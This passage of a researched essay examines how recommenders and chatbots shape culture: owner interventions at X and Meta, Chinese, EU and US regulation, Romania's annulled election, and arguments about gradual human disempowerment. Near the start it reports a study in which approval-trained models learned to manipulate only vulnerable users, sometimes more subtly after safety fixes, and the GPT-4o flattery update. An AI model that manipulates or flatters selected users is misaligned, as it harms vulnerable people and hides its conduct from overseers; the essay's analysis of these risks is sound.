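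Suppose an honest reply gets a thumbs-up from 60% of users, vulnerable or not, while a manipulative reply gets one from 90% of vulnerable users but only 30% of the others. A model trained to maximize thumbs-ups would learn to manipulate only the vulnerable users.

| Strategy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 60.0% |
| Manipulative with everyone | 31.2% |
| Manipulative only with the vulnerable 2% | 60.6% |

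The selective strategy scores 0.6 percentage points higher, so training will favour it if the model can tell the users apart. A manager who watched average approval would see only a slight improvement. An inspector who read 30 random conversations would have a 55% chance of finding no vulnerable users.

Williams and Carroll tried more safety training and a second model that filters out bad replies during training. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by making the manipulation subtler.

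Like most research on recommenders that change their users, this experiment used simulated users. For chatbots, there is also a case involving real users. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the training signal that had limited flattery. This is evidence that training on approval can make a deployed chatbot worse at giving honest advice, but not that the model learned to change what its users wanted, since flattery appeals to desires people already have.

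Advertising could add a second incentive by giving a chatbot's owner a reason to prolong conversations, just as it gives a feed's owner a reason to prolong scrolling. OpenAI says its pilot of advertisements in ChatGPT reached annualized revenue of more than $100 million in under six weeks. Whether this incentive affects the model's behavior depends on whether the company uses conversation length or clicks on advertisements in training.

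### Language models that rank feeds

Engineers can also use a language model to help rank a feed. While X's Phoenix predicts what a user will do, a language model can evaluate the text of a post using a written instruction, such as "move down posts that express contempt for people who vote differently". The browser extension in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues identified hostile political posts in roughly this way.

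Such a ranker makes it easier to steer qualities that clicks don't measure. A company could use it to keep contemptuous posts below a set share of attention, much as a music service could hold folk songs at 10% of exposure. The company would then control the tone of a feed, but not how tolerant its readers are. Creators could also learn to phrase their contempt in ways the model doesn't detect.

Errors matter a lot at this scale. Suppose 10% of posts are hostile, and the model correctly flags 90% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will flag 13.5% of all posts, and a third of those will be harmless. If the mistakes fall mostly on one group's slang or sense of humour, the feed will hide more of that group's posts, even though the instruction didn't mention the group.

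### Whether language models are a technology like print

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues against treating language models as intelligent agents. It compares them to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which also changed how people store and use what others know. *AI as Social Technology*, by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, extends the argument, calling it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. On this view, a gardener who asks a chatbot how to prune an apple tree is drawing on what other gardeners know, and the model is an unusually convenient way to reach it.

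Much of the evidence fits this view. In the persuasion experiments, the chatbots' advantage came mainly from the large number of claims they could supply, most of which people had already written down somewhere. Knowing the listener's age, gender or politics helped them very little. A human debater with a good library and unlimited time between messages might do about as well. The spread of "delve" also fits, since the models learned the word from human writing and used it more often than people had.

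The comparison is much less reassuring about whether language models could steer a culture. Markets and bureaucracies steer people without being agents, and owners have used printing presses to steer the public. If Farrell and colleagues are right, a model is less likely to pursue aims of its own, but a company could still use one to influence people, and a whole society could still drift in a direction nobody chose.

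Language models are also easier for their owners to change than print is. When a publisher revises an encyclopedia, the old edition stays on people's shelves and a reader can compare the two. A company can change its chatbot's answers for hundreds of millions of people on the same day, and most of them keep no copy of the old answers. Competing chatbots offer some protection, as competing newspapers do, if people consult more than one.

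The models trained by Williams and Carroll are harder to compare with older technologies such as libraries, because they learned which users they could mislead, which a library doesn't do. Farrell and Shalizi could reply that a bureaucracy sometimes does. If a government judges an office by its satisfaction scores, the staff may learn to fob off the people least likely to complain, even if nobody tells them to. But the comparison then gives reason to worry, because people have often found it hard to make bureaucracies serve their intended purposes.

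## Who sets the goals of recommenders

A recommender's purpose is defined by weights and training targets in a company's private files, which a few employees can change in an afternoon. A tax office's purpose, by contrast, is defined by a law that anyone can read and a parliament can amend. Controlling a feed requires being able to set the weights and targets, see the effects, and adjust them in response. Owners, governments, organised outsiders and ordinary users all have some of these abilities, but to very unequal degrees.

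### What X's owner has changed

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and later renamed it X. In February 2023, his post about the Super Bowl got about 9 million views, while President Biden's got about 29 million. Platformer, citing interviews with staff and internal messages, reported that about 80 people worked on the supposed fault behind Musk's lower count, and that the company then multiplied the ranking scores of his posts by 1,000. People who had never followed him saw his posts throughout their feeds. Musk joked about this in public. The company soon reduced the boost, according to Platformer.

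This was a tight control loop. Musk had a goal, could see from the view count under each post how far he was from it, and employed people who could change the ranking overnight. But he controlled only how often people saw his posts, and nobody measured whether they came to agree with him.

The evidence for other changes varies a lot.

| Year | Change at X | Evidence | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
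| 2023 | Multiplied the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000 | Staff accounts and internal messages | Any effect on opinions |
| 2023 | Multiplied paying subscribers' scores by 4 for their followers and by 2 for others | Published code | How much extra attention they gained |
| 2023 | Gave posts with links less attention | Musk's own statement | The size of the penalty |
| 2024 | Boosted Musk's posts from mid-July | A jump in his figures | Whether anyone changed the ranking |
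| 2025 | Promoted informative and entertaining posts over negative ones | Musk's announcement | Whether feeds became less negative |

The 2024 claim comes from Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic, two Australian researchers who compared Musk's posts with those of other prominent accounts. From about 13 July, the day Musk endorsed Donald Trump, his posts got 138% more views and 238% more reposts than before. A hidden boost would explain this, but so would the attempt to assassinate Trump that day, which could have raised public interest in his richest supporter without any change to the code.

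Twitter's code release in March 2023 caused a similar argument, because it contained a label for Musk's posts alongside labels for Democrats and Republicans. The company said it used the labels only to collect statistics, and deleted them. A label does not itself raise anyone's score, but this one provided the sensing half of a control loop by letting engineers check how each new version of the ranking affected their employer's audience.

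Meta's owner, Mark Zuckerberg, has also changed how much political content people see. In February 2024 the company said it would stop recommending political posts from accounts that people did not follow on Instagram and Threads. In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that such posts would return. Few newspaper owners could make a comparable change for so many readers. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, is still investigating the visibility of political content on Meta's platforms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*.

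### What owners cannot afford

Musk said in July 2023 that X's advertising revenue had fallen by about half. He could absorb the loss because he owned most of the company and was extremely rich, but an owner with less money would have had to win the advertisers back. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so other shareholders cannot overrule him, but they can sell their shares, and users can leave for TikTok. Facebook was slow to correct its 2018 ranking change and would do so only as far as engagement allowed, which suggests that these pressures matter a great deal.

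An owner therefore has the most freedom over choices that barely reduce engagement. Showing more of one politician and less of another may have almost no effect on engagement if the two are equally entertaining. Replacing entertainment with something people ought to watch reduces engagement much more. This makes it easier for an owner to favour a politician than to improve public taste in general.

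### China's rules on recommendation

China's government openly tells companies what their recommenders should promote. The Cyberspace Administration of China (the country's internet regulator) and three other state bodies issued rules on algorithmic recommendation that took effect on 1 March 2022. In translation, Article 6 requires companies to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", an official phrase for uplifting content that fits the Communist Party's message. Article 11 requires them to display content with these values prominently on front pages, in lists of popular searches and in pop-up windows.

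Other articles give users protections that many European campaigners would like. Article 8 forbids models that lead people into addiction or excessive spending. Article 17 requires companies to offer an easy way to turn off personalised recommendations and to let people delete the tags that describe their interests. Article 24 requires a service that can influence public opinion or mobilise the public to register its algorithm within ten working days of launch and submit a safety self-assessment.

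The maximum fine under the provisions is 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), which is trivial for a large company. The power to close a product is a much greater threat. In April 2018, before the provisions existed, regulators made ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, permanently shut down a popular joke app. ByteDance's founder publicly apologised, saying the product had departed from socialist values, and promised to hire thousands more people to review content.

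The regulator published the first 30 registered algorithms in August 2022. From November 2024 to February 2025, it ran a campaign against several abuses, including manipulated popularity lists and feeds that trap people in "information cocoons" of similar material. In September 2025, it punished the large social platforms Weibo, Kuaishou and Xiaohongshu for filling prominent places in their lists with celebrity gossip.

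These punishments complete a control loop over the part of culture that appears on front pages. Officials have a standard, can see when a page departs from it, and can make the company correct it. The loop is much weaker for the personal feeds below the front page, because no official can watch what a billion people see. It also doesn't measure belief, since someone can scroll past a story praising a model worker every morning without becoming fonder of the Party.

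Companies also keep their own goals. Kuaishou's engineers judged their new recommender partly by how long people stayed in the app, a measure that may conflict with a ban on encouraging addiction. The state can add requirements to a commercial ranking, but it still depends on companies that make money from people's attention.

### Who controls TikTok in the United States

American politicians feared that China's government could use TikTok to influence people in the United States. In 2024 Congress ordered TikTok's owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business or lose access to the country's app stores. Under the law, the sale had to end "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm" between the business and ByteDance.

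The court cases did not establish that any manipulation had happened. The government acknowledged having no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. When the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, it relied on the danger from the collection of Americans' data and did not decide whether fear of manipulation alone would have been enough.

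A year later, a deal put the American business into a new joint venture. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an investment company from Abu Dhabi, each took 15%, and ByteDance kept 19.9%. The venture said it would retrain the recommender on American users' data, test and update it, and keep it in Oracle's data centres. ByteDance's side kept the advertising and online shopping businesses.

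The transfer determined who may retrain the algorithm, but the announced terms included no new ranking objective. If the new owners also want people to watch as long as possible, retraining could produce much the same feed. Tama Leaver, a professor of internet studies, expects a larger difference. He told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, that the American version looked like "almost a complete fork", meaning a separate product that develops in its own direction.

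Days after the transfer, users complained that videos criticising the government's immigration raids were getting no views. The venture blamed a power failure at a data centre, and California's governor announced a review. Either a power failure or a secret instruction could stop a video from spreading, and people outside the company had no quick way to tell which had happened. The same was true when ByteDance was in charge.

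### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates how platforms manage recommenders. Its strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Most of the rules on recommenders are in four articles.

| Article | Main duty |
|---|---|
| 27 | Explain "the main parameters used in their recommender systems" and any options for changing them |
| 34 | Assess "any systemic risks in the Union" from the service, including risks to elections and to minors |
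| 35 | Adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective mitigation measures" against those risks, such as changing the recommender |
| 38 | Offer at least one version of each recommender "which is not based on profiling" |

Article 27 covers all but the smallest platforms, while the other three articles apply only to the very large ones. None of the four specifies what a feed should maximise. A company can keep ranking for viewing time as long as it explains this, looks for any harm from the ranking and deals with what it finds.

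In November 2026, regulators came closer to choosing the goal themselves. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, TikTok keeps recommending more of whatever people interact with, even if the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission calls the result a "rabbit hole".

Suppose a girl with an eating disorder watches ten videos about dieting for 40 seconds each and presses "not interested" on one of them. The recommender then has 400 seconds of apparent interest and one objection. Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* reports the Commission's view that TikTok gives viewing time more weight than such choices. The Commission's suggested remedies include disabling viewing time as a signal altogether. Removing such a signal would change the system's goal. On X, for example, whose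 weights are public, an expected minute of viewing adds 0.24 points to a post's score, as much as a 48% chance of a like.

TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives people direct control over what they see, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. The finding is preliminary, and TikTok can respond before any decision. If the Commission confirms it, the fine could reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, reportedly hoped for up to $186 billion in revenue in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion.

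The European Commission has made similar preliminary findings about addiction. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (February 2026) names the app's "highly personalised recommender system" alongside infinite scrolling, autoplay and notifications. In July, the Commission reached a comparable view of Instagram and Facebook, which Meta disputes. Later that month, it told TikTok to stop recommending minors' videos to other people through the For You feed.

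By late 2026 the Commission had issued 20 preliminary findings under the Act but fined only three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, a German newspaper report. Two of them, Temu and AliExpress, are online shops. The third, X, was fined €120 million in December 2025 over its blue check marks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. No social network has yet paid a fine under the Act for the way it ranks posts. The Commission says its decisions must stand up in court and that it wants better services more than fines, while its critics think it is too timid.

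In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to give Dutch users a simple and lasting way to choose a feed not based on profiling. Meta's apps had been returning users to the profiled feed when they closed and reopened the app. Meta said it would appeal.

The Act also relies heavily on companies to find their own faults. Vergnolle (2026) points out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that X produced three annual risk reports without assessing its chatbot Grok, which people later used to undress others, including children, in photographs. A company that can leave a whole chatbot out of its report could also overlook a slow change in the tone of its feed, which outsiders would find much harder to notice than the missing chatbot.

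### American courts and feeds for minors

In the United States, lawsuits have produced the largest changes so far. On 26 August 2026 Meta agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay up to about $17 billion to end a trial over claims that it had deliberately made Instagram and Facebook addictive to children. A federal judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

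Meta will limit teenagers to two hours a day by default, and only a parent can raise the limit, according to EPIC, an American privacy group. Teenagers can also switch to a chronological feed and turn off autoplay, and parents can make either setting the default. An independent auditor with "expansive access to information and resources" will check what Meta does, according to the announcement quoted in OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026).

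These terms limit how long a teenager uses the feed but leave Meta free to choose what the personalised version maximises. Prothom Alo's *Meta, US states agree $16.7b settlement in landmark teen safety case* reports that messaging and long videos do not count towards the two hours. A ranking that moved teenagers from short clips to long videos could therefore keep them in the app for longer without breaking the limit.

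The deal also shows how competition limits an owner. If rival platforms accept equivalent rules, Meta's overnight lockout will grow from six hours to nine, and the daily allowance will shrink to an hour per app. About 30% of the money, or $5.3 billion, depends on TikTok and YouTube adopting similar protections and together paying the same amount, according to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Meta argues that teenagers move between dozens of apps, so restrictions by one company would solve little. Meta also benefits if its rivals bear the same costs.

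The payments run over ten years and average $1.7 billion a year, which is about three days of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. This may be a low price for keeping the ranking objective.

Juries have gone further and found companies at fault. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. By the end of October Meta had settled with both plaintiffs in the next case, leaving Snap, Snapchat's owner, as the only defendant expected to face trial, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *Meta reaches $16.68B settlement with states over social media harms to children*, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading people about safety, and in August a judge added $567 million and ordered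 new protections for young users. Meta plans to appeal.

A negligence verdict means a company failed to take reasonable care and harmed a particular person. It is poor evidence about a whole generation, because lawyers choose the strongest cases and each jury hears about only one person.

Legislatures in California and New York passed laws in 2024 that bar platforms from showing minors "addictive feeds" without a parent's consent. Technology companies challenged California's law as a restriction on speech, and a federal appeals court let most of it stand in September 2025.

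How far such laws can go depends partly on whether a ranking expresses somebody's views. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about what to include in a feed as speech, much like a newspaper editor's. It did not decide whether the same applies to algorithms that "respond solely to how users act online". An owner who demotes posts he dislikes may therefore have stronger protection than one whose software promotes whatever people watch, which could make deliberate steering by owners harder to regulate.

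A settlement avoids the constitutional problem because the company agrees to the terms. Some observers objected that the states had won concessions that would not survive a constitutional challenge if a law or court order imposed them (Jackson, 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*).

### The annulled election in Romania

People who cannot change a ranking can still try to manipulate its results. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent candidate for president of Romania, polled in single digits in most surveys and declared no campaign spending. On 24 November 2024 he won the first round with 23% of the vote, after his videos spread widely on TikTok. On 6 December, two days before the final round, the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

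The court relied on documents from Romania's intelligence services that described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the last two weeks of the campaign, and a TikTok user who had paid $381,000 to accounts promoting Georgescu. Influencers also made videos about the qualities of an ideal president, and coordinated accounts filled the comments with Georgescu's name. A recommender that treats comments as a sign of interest would show those videos to more people. Making something look popular can attract more people to it, as in the Music Lab experiment with the reversed song chart.

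There is good evidence that people coordinated accounts and paid for undeclared promotion, but it is much less clear who organised it. The documents suggested that a state was involved, and many people assumed it was Russia, but the documents contained no proof. Romanian journalists then reported that tax investigators had traced one influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party, a mainstream party with its own candidate. Somebody may have hijacked that campaign for Georgescu, or it may have been badly designed.

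No published evidence establishes how many of Georgescu's video views came from the fake activity, or how many votes came from those views. The Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that a court should not annul an election solely on the basis of classified intelligence. The vote also reflected real anger. After the authorities barred Georgescu from the rerun, another nationalist, George Simion, won 41% in the first round in May 2025 but lost the second to Nicușor Dan.

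Whoever promoted Georgescu could see view counts and change tactics, but did not control the ranking. TikTok could delete the accounts or change how much a comment counted in the ranking whenever it noticed. This kind of steering works best the first time, when the company isn't looking for it, but one success may be enough in an election.

### What users can change

The simplest choice users have is to switch to a chronological feed. In the 2023 X experiment, about a quarter of participants were already using one. The participants were active users who had agreed to take part in a study, so the share among all users may well be lower. Switching also doesn't remove the accounts a person followed on the algorithm's recommendation.

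Buttons such as "not interested" are supposed to let users correct a feed without abandoning it. In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation, which campaigns for a healthier internet, tested YouTube's controls with more than 20,000 volunteers. It estimated that "not interested" prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations, while blocking a channel prevented 43%. Research reviewed in *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) found that people rarely use such controls.

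Companies also know that some of their safety tools are little used or have little effect. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, admitted at the August 2026 trial that he had promoted new tools for teenagers without disclosing how few had adopted them in early tests. Internal TikTok figures quoted in a Kentucky lawsuit show that a prompt about time limits reduced teenagers' use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107.

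Sliders could give users finer control over what they are recommended. For *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a mock-up of TikTok in which people could raise or lower the influence of five kinds of data, including their searches, clicks and friends' activity. A coloured mark on each video showed which kind of data had mattered most. The 19 people interviewed wanted this kind of control, though interviews about a mock-up cannot show whether they would keep using it.

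Such sliders change the information the recommender uses, but the company still sets its goal. If a user turns down the influence of her friends, the system may become worse at predicting what will keep her watching, but it will still choose recommendations for that purpose.

CTRL-Rec lets users add a goal of their own in plain language, such as a request for respectful posts by people who disagree with them. A language model first judges how well many items fit many simulated requests. Two smaller models learn to approximate these judgements by comparing lists of numbers, as X's Phoenix does when it matches posts to users. The system can then search a huge catalogue without asking a language model about every item. In its basic form, the new score is

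score = usual score + w × fit with the request

where w sets how much the request counts. In the invented feed with the puppy and the complaint about cyclists, their usual scores were 0.20 and 0.54 when a reply counted ten times as much as a like. Suppose a user asks for fewer arguments, and the fit is 0.9 for the puppy and 0.1 for the complaint.

| Weight of the request (w) | Puppy | Complaint | Winner |
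|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.54 | Complaint |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.56 | Complaint |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.59 | Puppy |
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.64 | Puppy |

The request changes the order only if w is above 0.425. Companies usually choose weights through A/B tests, so a company that judged the feature by viewing time could keep w too low for the request to matter. Users would have a real say in the goal if the platform let them set w themselves, an option Carroll and colleagues note.

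Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, tested the system on films. Each spent eight minutes with ordinary filters for genre and decade, and eight minutes with the same filters plus written requests. With written requests, their ratings on a seven-point scale rose from 4.4 to 5.4 for control and from 3.2 to 6.2 for how easily they could express what they wanted. They marked about as many films as interesting either way, which suggests that control need not reduce engagement. But these were film enthusiasts choosing something to watch, and a tired person opening a video app may not type anything. The system also can't yet handle a request about a whole feed, such as making half of it local news.

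### Few people, with a poor view of the effects

Every change described here began with people. An owner wanted more views, officials wanted less celebrity gossip, or a campaign exploited a rule that engineers had written. These changes can all be explained without a recommender that has its own goals, though outsiders could easily miss such a recommender if one existed.

There is strong evidence that people have deliberately steered what appears on a screen, such as Musk's view count or a Chinese list of popular searches, but only weak evidence that they have steered what people believe. Even in Romania, where alleged steering led a court to cancel an election, nobody has shown how many votes it changed.

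The people who set a recommender's goal often choose viewing time or return visits without aiming to influence culture, and they may never check what else changes. TikTok had the power to change its recommender, one of the world's largest. But if the Commission is right, the company ran it for years without adequately assessing what repeated videos about sadness do to vulnerable people, so it would not have known whether a change was needed.

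## The argument that people could lose control of their culture

So far, people have set the goals of recommenders and chatbots, often without checking what else these systems change. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose even this influence. They use the phrase to mean a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces human participation in them. This could happen without any AI seizing power or wanting it, because companies, governments and individuals each adopt AI when it is cheaper or works better, and human influence shrinks as they do.

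Their argument about culture has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Culture has served people fairly well, partly because it needed people to make it, pass it on and choose what to keep.
2. AI can take over all of these roles.
3. Ideas and habits will then succeed by spreading among and through machines, whether or not they are good for people.
4. Changes in culture will weaken the political and economic means of correcting the problem.
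5. People could therefore lose their influence over culture permanently.

### Why culture has needed people

Some ideas, such as a good recipe or a fair way to settle disputes, spread because they help the people who adopt them. Others are parasitic and spread by exploiting people's weaknesses. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even a parasitic idea has needed living people to carry it, so a custom that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. The Shakers, a celibate Christian sect, had several thousand members in the United States in the mid-19th century and now have only a handful.

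The historical evidence for this premise is decent, but the protection is slow and unreliable. For decades, the Fore kept a funeral custom that was killing them by spreading kuru. Researchers also disagree about how strongly competition between groups has shaped culture.

Machines could weaken the protection by continuing to spread an idea after its followers had gone. A sect with three members could have a million machines constantly spreading its beliefs, though people would still have to listen for those beliefs to affect how anyone lives.

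There is also good evidence that AI already takes part in making, passing on and selecting culture. The claim that it will replace people in all these roles is a forecast, and Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has ever seen a culture that doesn't depend on people. They expect people to turn to AI for patience and affection that other people don't have time to give. As more of social life passes through AI, they argue, avoiding it will make life harder, much as not having a lawyer makes it harder to deal with a court.

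### When machines do some of the choosing

Kulveit and colleagues' early example of machine selection is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and newspapers wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. Models from other companies, including Meta's Llama 3.1, could then take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney also spread because people found it fascinating, so the case is weak evidence that machines selected what survived.

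People's preferences could stop deciding what spreads even while people still make most of the choices. Suppose two kinds of story start out equally common. Each month, people's choices multiply the stories they prefer by 1.2 and leave the rest unchanged. Software's choices multiply stories that are easy to summarise by 1.5 and leave the rest unchanged. If software makes a share m of all choices, the monthly growth of each kind is

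stories people prefer: 1.2 × (1 − m) + m

stories software favours: (1 − m) + 1.5 × m

| Share of choices made by software | Share of stories that people prefer, after 20 months |
|---|---|
| 0% | 97% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 30% | 46% |
| 50% | 7% |

In this example, the stories people prefer start to become less common once software makes more than about 29% of the choices. The threshold is below half because the software selects more strongly for its stories than people do for theirs. If the software had learned to choose what people like, both would select the same stories and this decline would not occur. The argument therefore depends on machines having different criteria from people. That is plausible for software that rewards engagement but remains a forecast for most of culture.

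Kulveit and colleagues also worry that AI could invent and test new kinds of manipulation so quickly that people won't learn to resist one before the next arrives. It took people years to learn to distrust spam email, for example.

### Why correction might fail

People who dislike a change in their culture can pass laws against it or stop paying for it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these remedies can fail at the same time, because a company that profits from a cultural change can use the money to influence both politics and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

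Smoking is also evidence that correction can work. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, compared with about 12% in recent years. But the correction was slow, and it relied on human doctors, journalists, jurors and voters, and on employees who leaked company secrets. A commenter on Jan Kulveit's post *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025) tentatively suggested that people sometimes consider the consequences of their work and act against their incentives, whereas AI replacements would have narrower goals that suit the institution. If that is right, a company run by AI might have no employee willing to leak its secrets.

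A government that protects people from harmful AI-made culture by deciding what they may see also gains more power over how they understand the world, including how they judge the government. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden", because people then have to rely on the state to keep acting in their interests.

There is plenty of historical evidence that power in one part of society can be used to gain influence in another, but no such evidence supports the prediction that AI will make the result irreversible. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measurements that would help test this prediction, including the share of widely consumed content created mainly by people and the depth of people's relationships with AI.

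Even if the forecast came true, human culture might not appear to be dying. Kulveit and colleagues compare the milder outcome to that of many Indigenous cultures in North America today. Artists from these cultures have better tools and wider audiences than before, but the cultures have little influence over the countries around them.

### A world built around what is easy to measure

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a related loss of influence in *What failure looks like* (2019). A campaign that wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try hundreds of messages and keep whichever works best. Trial and error is little help in helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because nobody can easily score the result.

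Machine learning can test far more strategies than people can, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. A police force could reduce reported crime by discouraging complaints, for example, and a company could raise profits by manipulating customers.

At first, people would notice such failures and choose better measures. Facebook tried this by awarding points for "meaningful" interactions, but the points ended up rewarding quarrels. Christiano thinks society would eventually become too complicated for people to repair by reasoning about it. They would have to rely on AI systems to repair it, and those systems would also pursue whatever was easy to measure.

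People might never all agree that something had gone wrong. They would be getting richer for a while, and they could reasonably argue about whether the machines' goals were any worse than those of shareholders. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper" and contrasts it with a sudden breakdown caused by AI systems that seek influence.

There is already a gap between what companies measure and what people value, and Christiano forecasts that human reasoning will become too weak to close it. He did not consider this the most likely future. In the comments, he wrote that in his median outcome, people make AI systems follow human intentions well enough to avoid catastrophe. In the same discussion, Carl Shulman argued that the slow decline is unstable. He reasoned that people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build better AI and to largely undo things like Facebook's manipulation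 of users for clicks, while people who had already lost the power to do that would soon lose nearly everything.

Shulman's optimism depends on whoever controls the trustworthy AI wanting to undo the manipulation. A company that earns money from clicks could instead use a perfectly obedient AI to get more clicks.

### How a society could lose its shared goals

Chin and colleagues describe humanity's goals as the result of billions of people arguing, persuading and imitating one another. Recommenders and language models now affect many of these exchanges, so they help determine which ideas gain a following.

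Suppose most people in a country would rank housing as its most serious problem if they thought about it. Posts about the national flag get more replies, so feeds show more of them. Newspapers cover the flag because their readers are discussing it, parties campaign on it, and the winning party takes office with plans for the flag but none for housing. Nobody has changed their mind about housing, no company planned this outcome, and no algorithm was optimizing for it. But the country has become worse at choosing its goals, so its people have lost some control that nobody else has gained.

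Chin and colleagues cite the experiment on X's algorithm as evidence, and suggest that even a modest bias could change what humanity wants if it compounds over months or years. The experiment is poor evidence of compounding, because its effect seems to have levelled off within weeks. But the flag example depends on newspapers and parties responding to what gets attention, as some European parties told Facebook they had done, rather than on people's opinions continuing to shift.

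People might also choose to stop setting their own goals. Chin and colleagues mention "AI successionists", who would accept AI replacing humanity, and a 2015 attempt to found a religion that worshipped an AI god. These groups are small, but Chin and colleagues think such an ideology could gain support.

### Limits on influence

Chin and colleagues suggest slowing down recommendations that are rapidly changing someone's ideology, so that the person has time to hear from the rest of society. To guard against small individual changes that together push the whole society in one direction, they propose that outside reviewers check random samples of what AI systems show people, and that regulators step in if the overall shift is too large or too fast. They also favour ranking posts by their appeal across political divides and asking the public what values AI systems should follow.

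Random checks of content could be quite inexpensive, and reviewers wouldn't need to know what any user believes. Suppose hostile political posts rise from 10% to 11% of what people see. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, a reviewer would need about 15,000 randomly chosen posts from before the change and another 15,000 from after it. The reviewer would need more if many of the posts came from the same feeds, since those posts would be similar.

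Slowing down an individual's feed is harder to justify, because the platform would have to monitor that person's political or religious beliefs. A rapid change in belief is also a poor sign of harm. If a woman sees through a violent cult in a week, a rule against rapid change might hide the posts that helped her leave.

### What people lose if they are content

If a system changes what people want and they are happy with the result, it is hard to say what they have lost. Kulveit and colleagues call a social system aligned to the extent that it satisfies what people want, though they recognise that culture also shapes those wants. By this definition, a culture that taught everyone to love whatever machines produced would be perfectly aligned.

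In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Étienne Brown (2026) suggests a different standard, authenticity, which means being one's true self. He examines two parts of it. One is acting on desires that you approve of having, which he calls volitional alignment. A smoker lacks it if he wants a cigarette but wishes he didn't. The other is self-understanding, which includes knowing what you want your desires to be.

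Brown argues that recommenders make volitional alignment harder because they learn from what people watch, which can differ from what they wish they watched. He cites an experiment by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song in which people could set hard-to-override limits on their phone use. Without being paid to, 78% set binding limits and were still using them in the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

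But recommendations can also help people understand themselves. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian or bisexual characters and Spotify offered her a "sapphic" playlist. Brown doesn't think House simply obeyed an algorithm, since the recommendations led her to ask a question that she then answered herself.

Recommendations can mislead people in the same way. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed fills with conservative religious posts. She concludes that she is behaving like a conservative and starts avoiding her family, but the system may have chosen the posts because of where she lives. Brown therefore wants recommenders to give users more control and to explain their recommendations. He recognises that these aims can conflict, because House would probably never have asked for a sapphic playlist.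 One solution is to tell users which group's tastes resemble theirs and ask whether they want more of the same.

Authenticity in this sense is good for detecting a conflict between what people do and what they wish they did, but it can miss a change that alters their wishes too. Suppose a man used to enjoy novels and wanted to read more of them. After years of watching short videos, he no longer enjoys novels or wishes he did. His desires agree with one another again, so he has full volitional alignment.

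If a person would still approve of a change in his tastes after learning what caused it, there is less reason to think he has lost anything. This test is only partial. Chin and colleagues point out that such a change feels like an authentic preference to the person who has it, so he may never ask what caused it. His new tastes would also influence whether he approves.

It also matters whether people can change back. The man can return to his old goal as long as he can still find good novels and friends who read them. Once publishers have given up on novels and his friends have forgotten them, he has lost that option, even though he doesn't miss it. Whether people can change back is a better test of control than whether they are happy, because control includes the ability to revise goals. But it can't be the only test, because every culture abandons some of its past, and people often don't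 object. Few mind, for example, that most people can't read Latin.

### Whether there was any control to lose

Chin and colleagues give the ozone layer as an example of humanity's collective control over its future. Scientists found that certain industrial chemicals were destroying the layer, governments agreed to ban them, and it is slowly recovering. The fall in smoking is a cultural example. In both cases people detected a problem and corrected it, though nobody was in charge of humanity. These examples count against some critics' claim that humanity never had control of its future and so cannot lose it, a view that Chin and colleagues attribute to Lee (2021).

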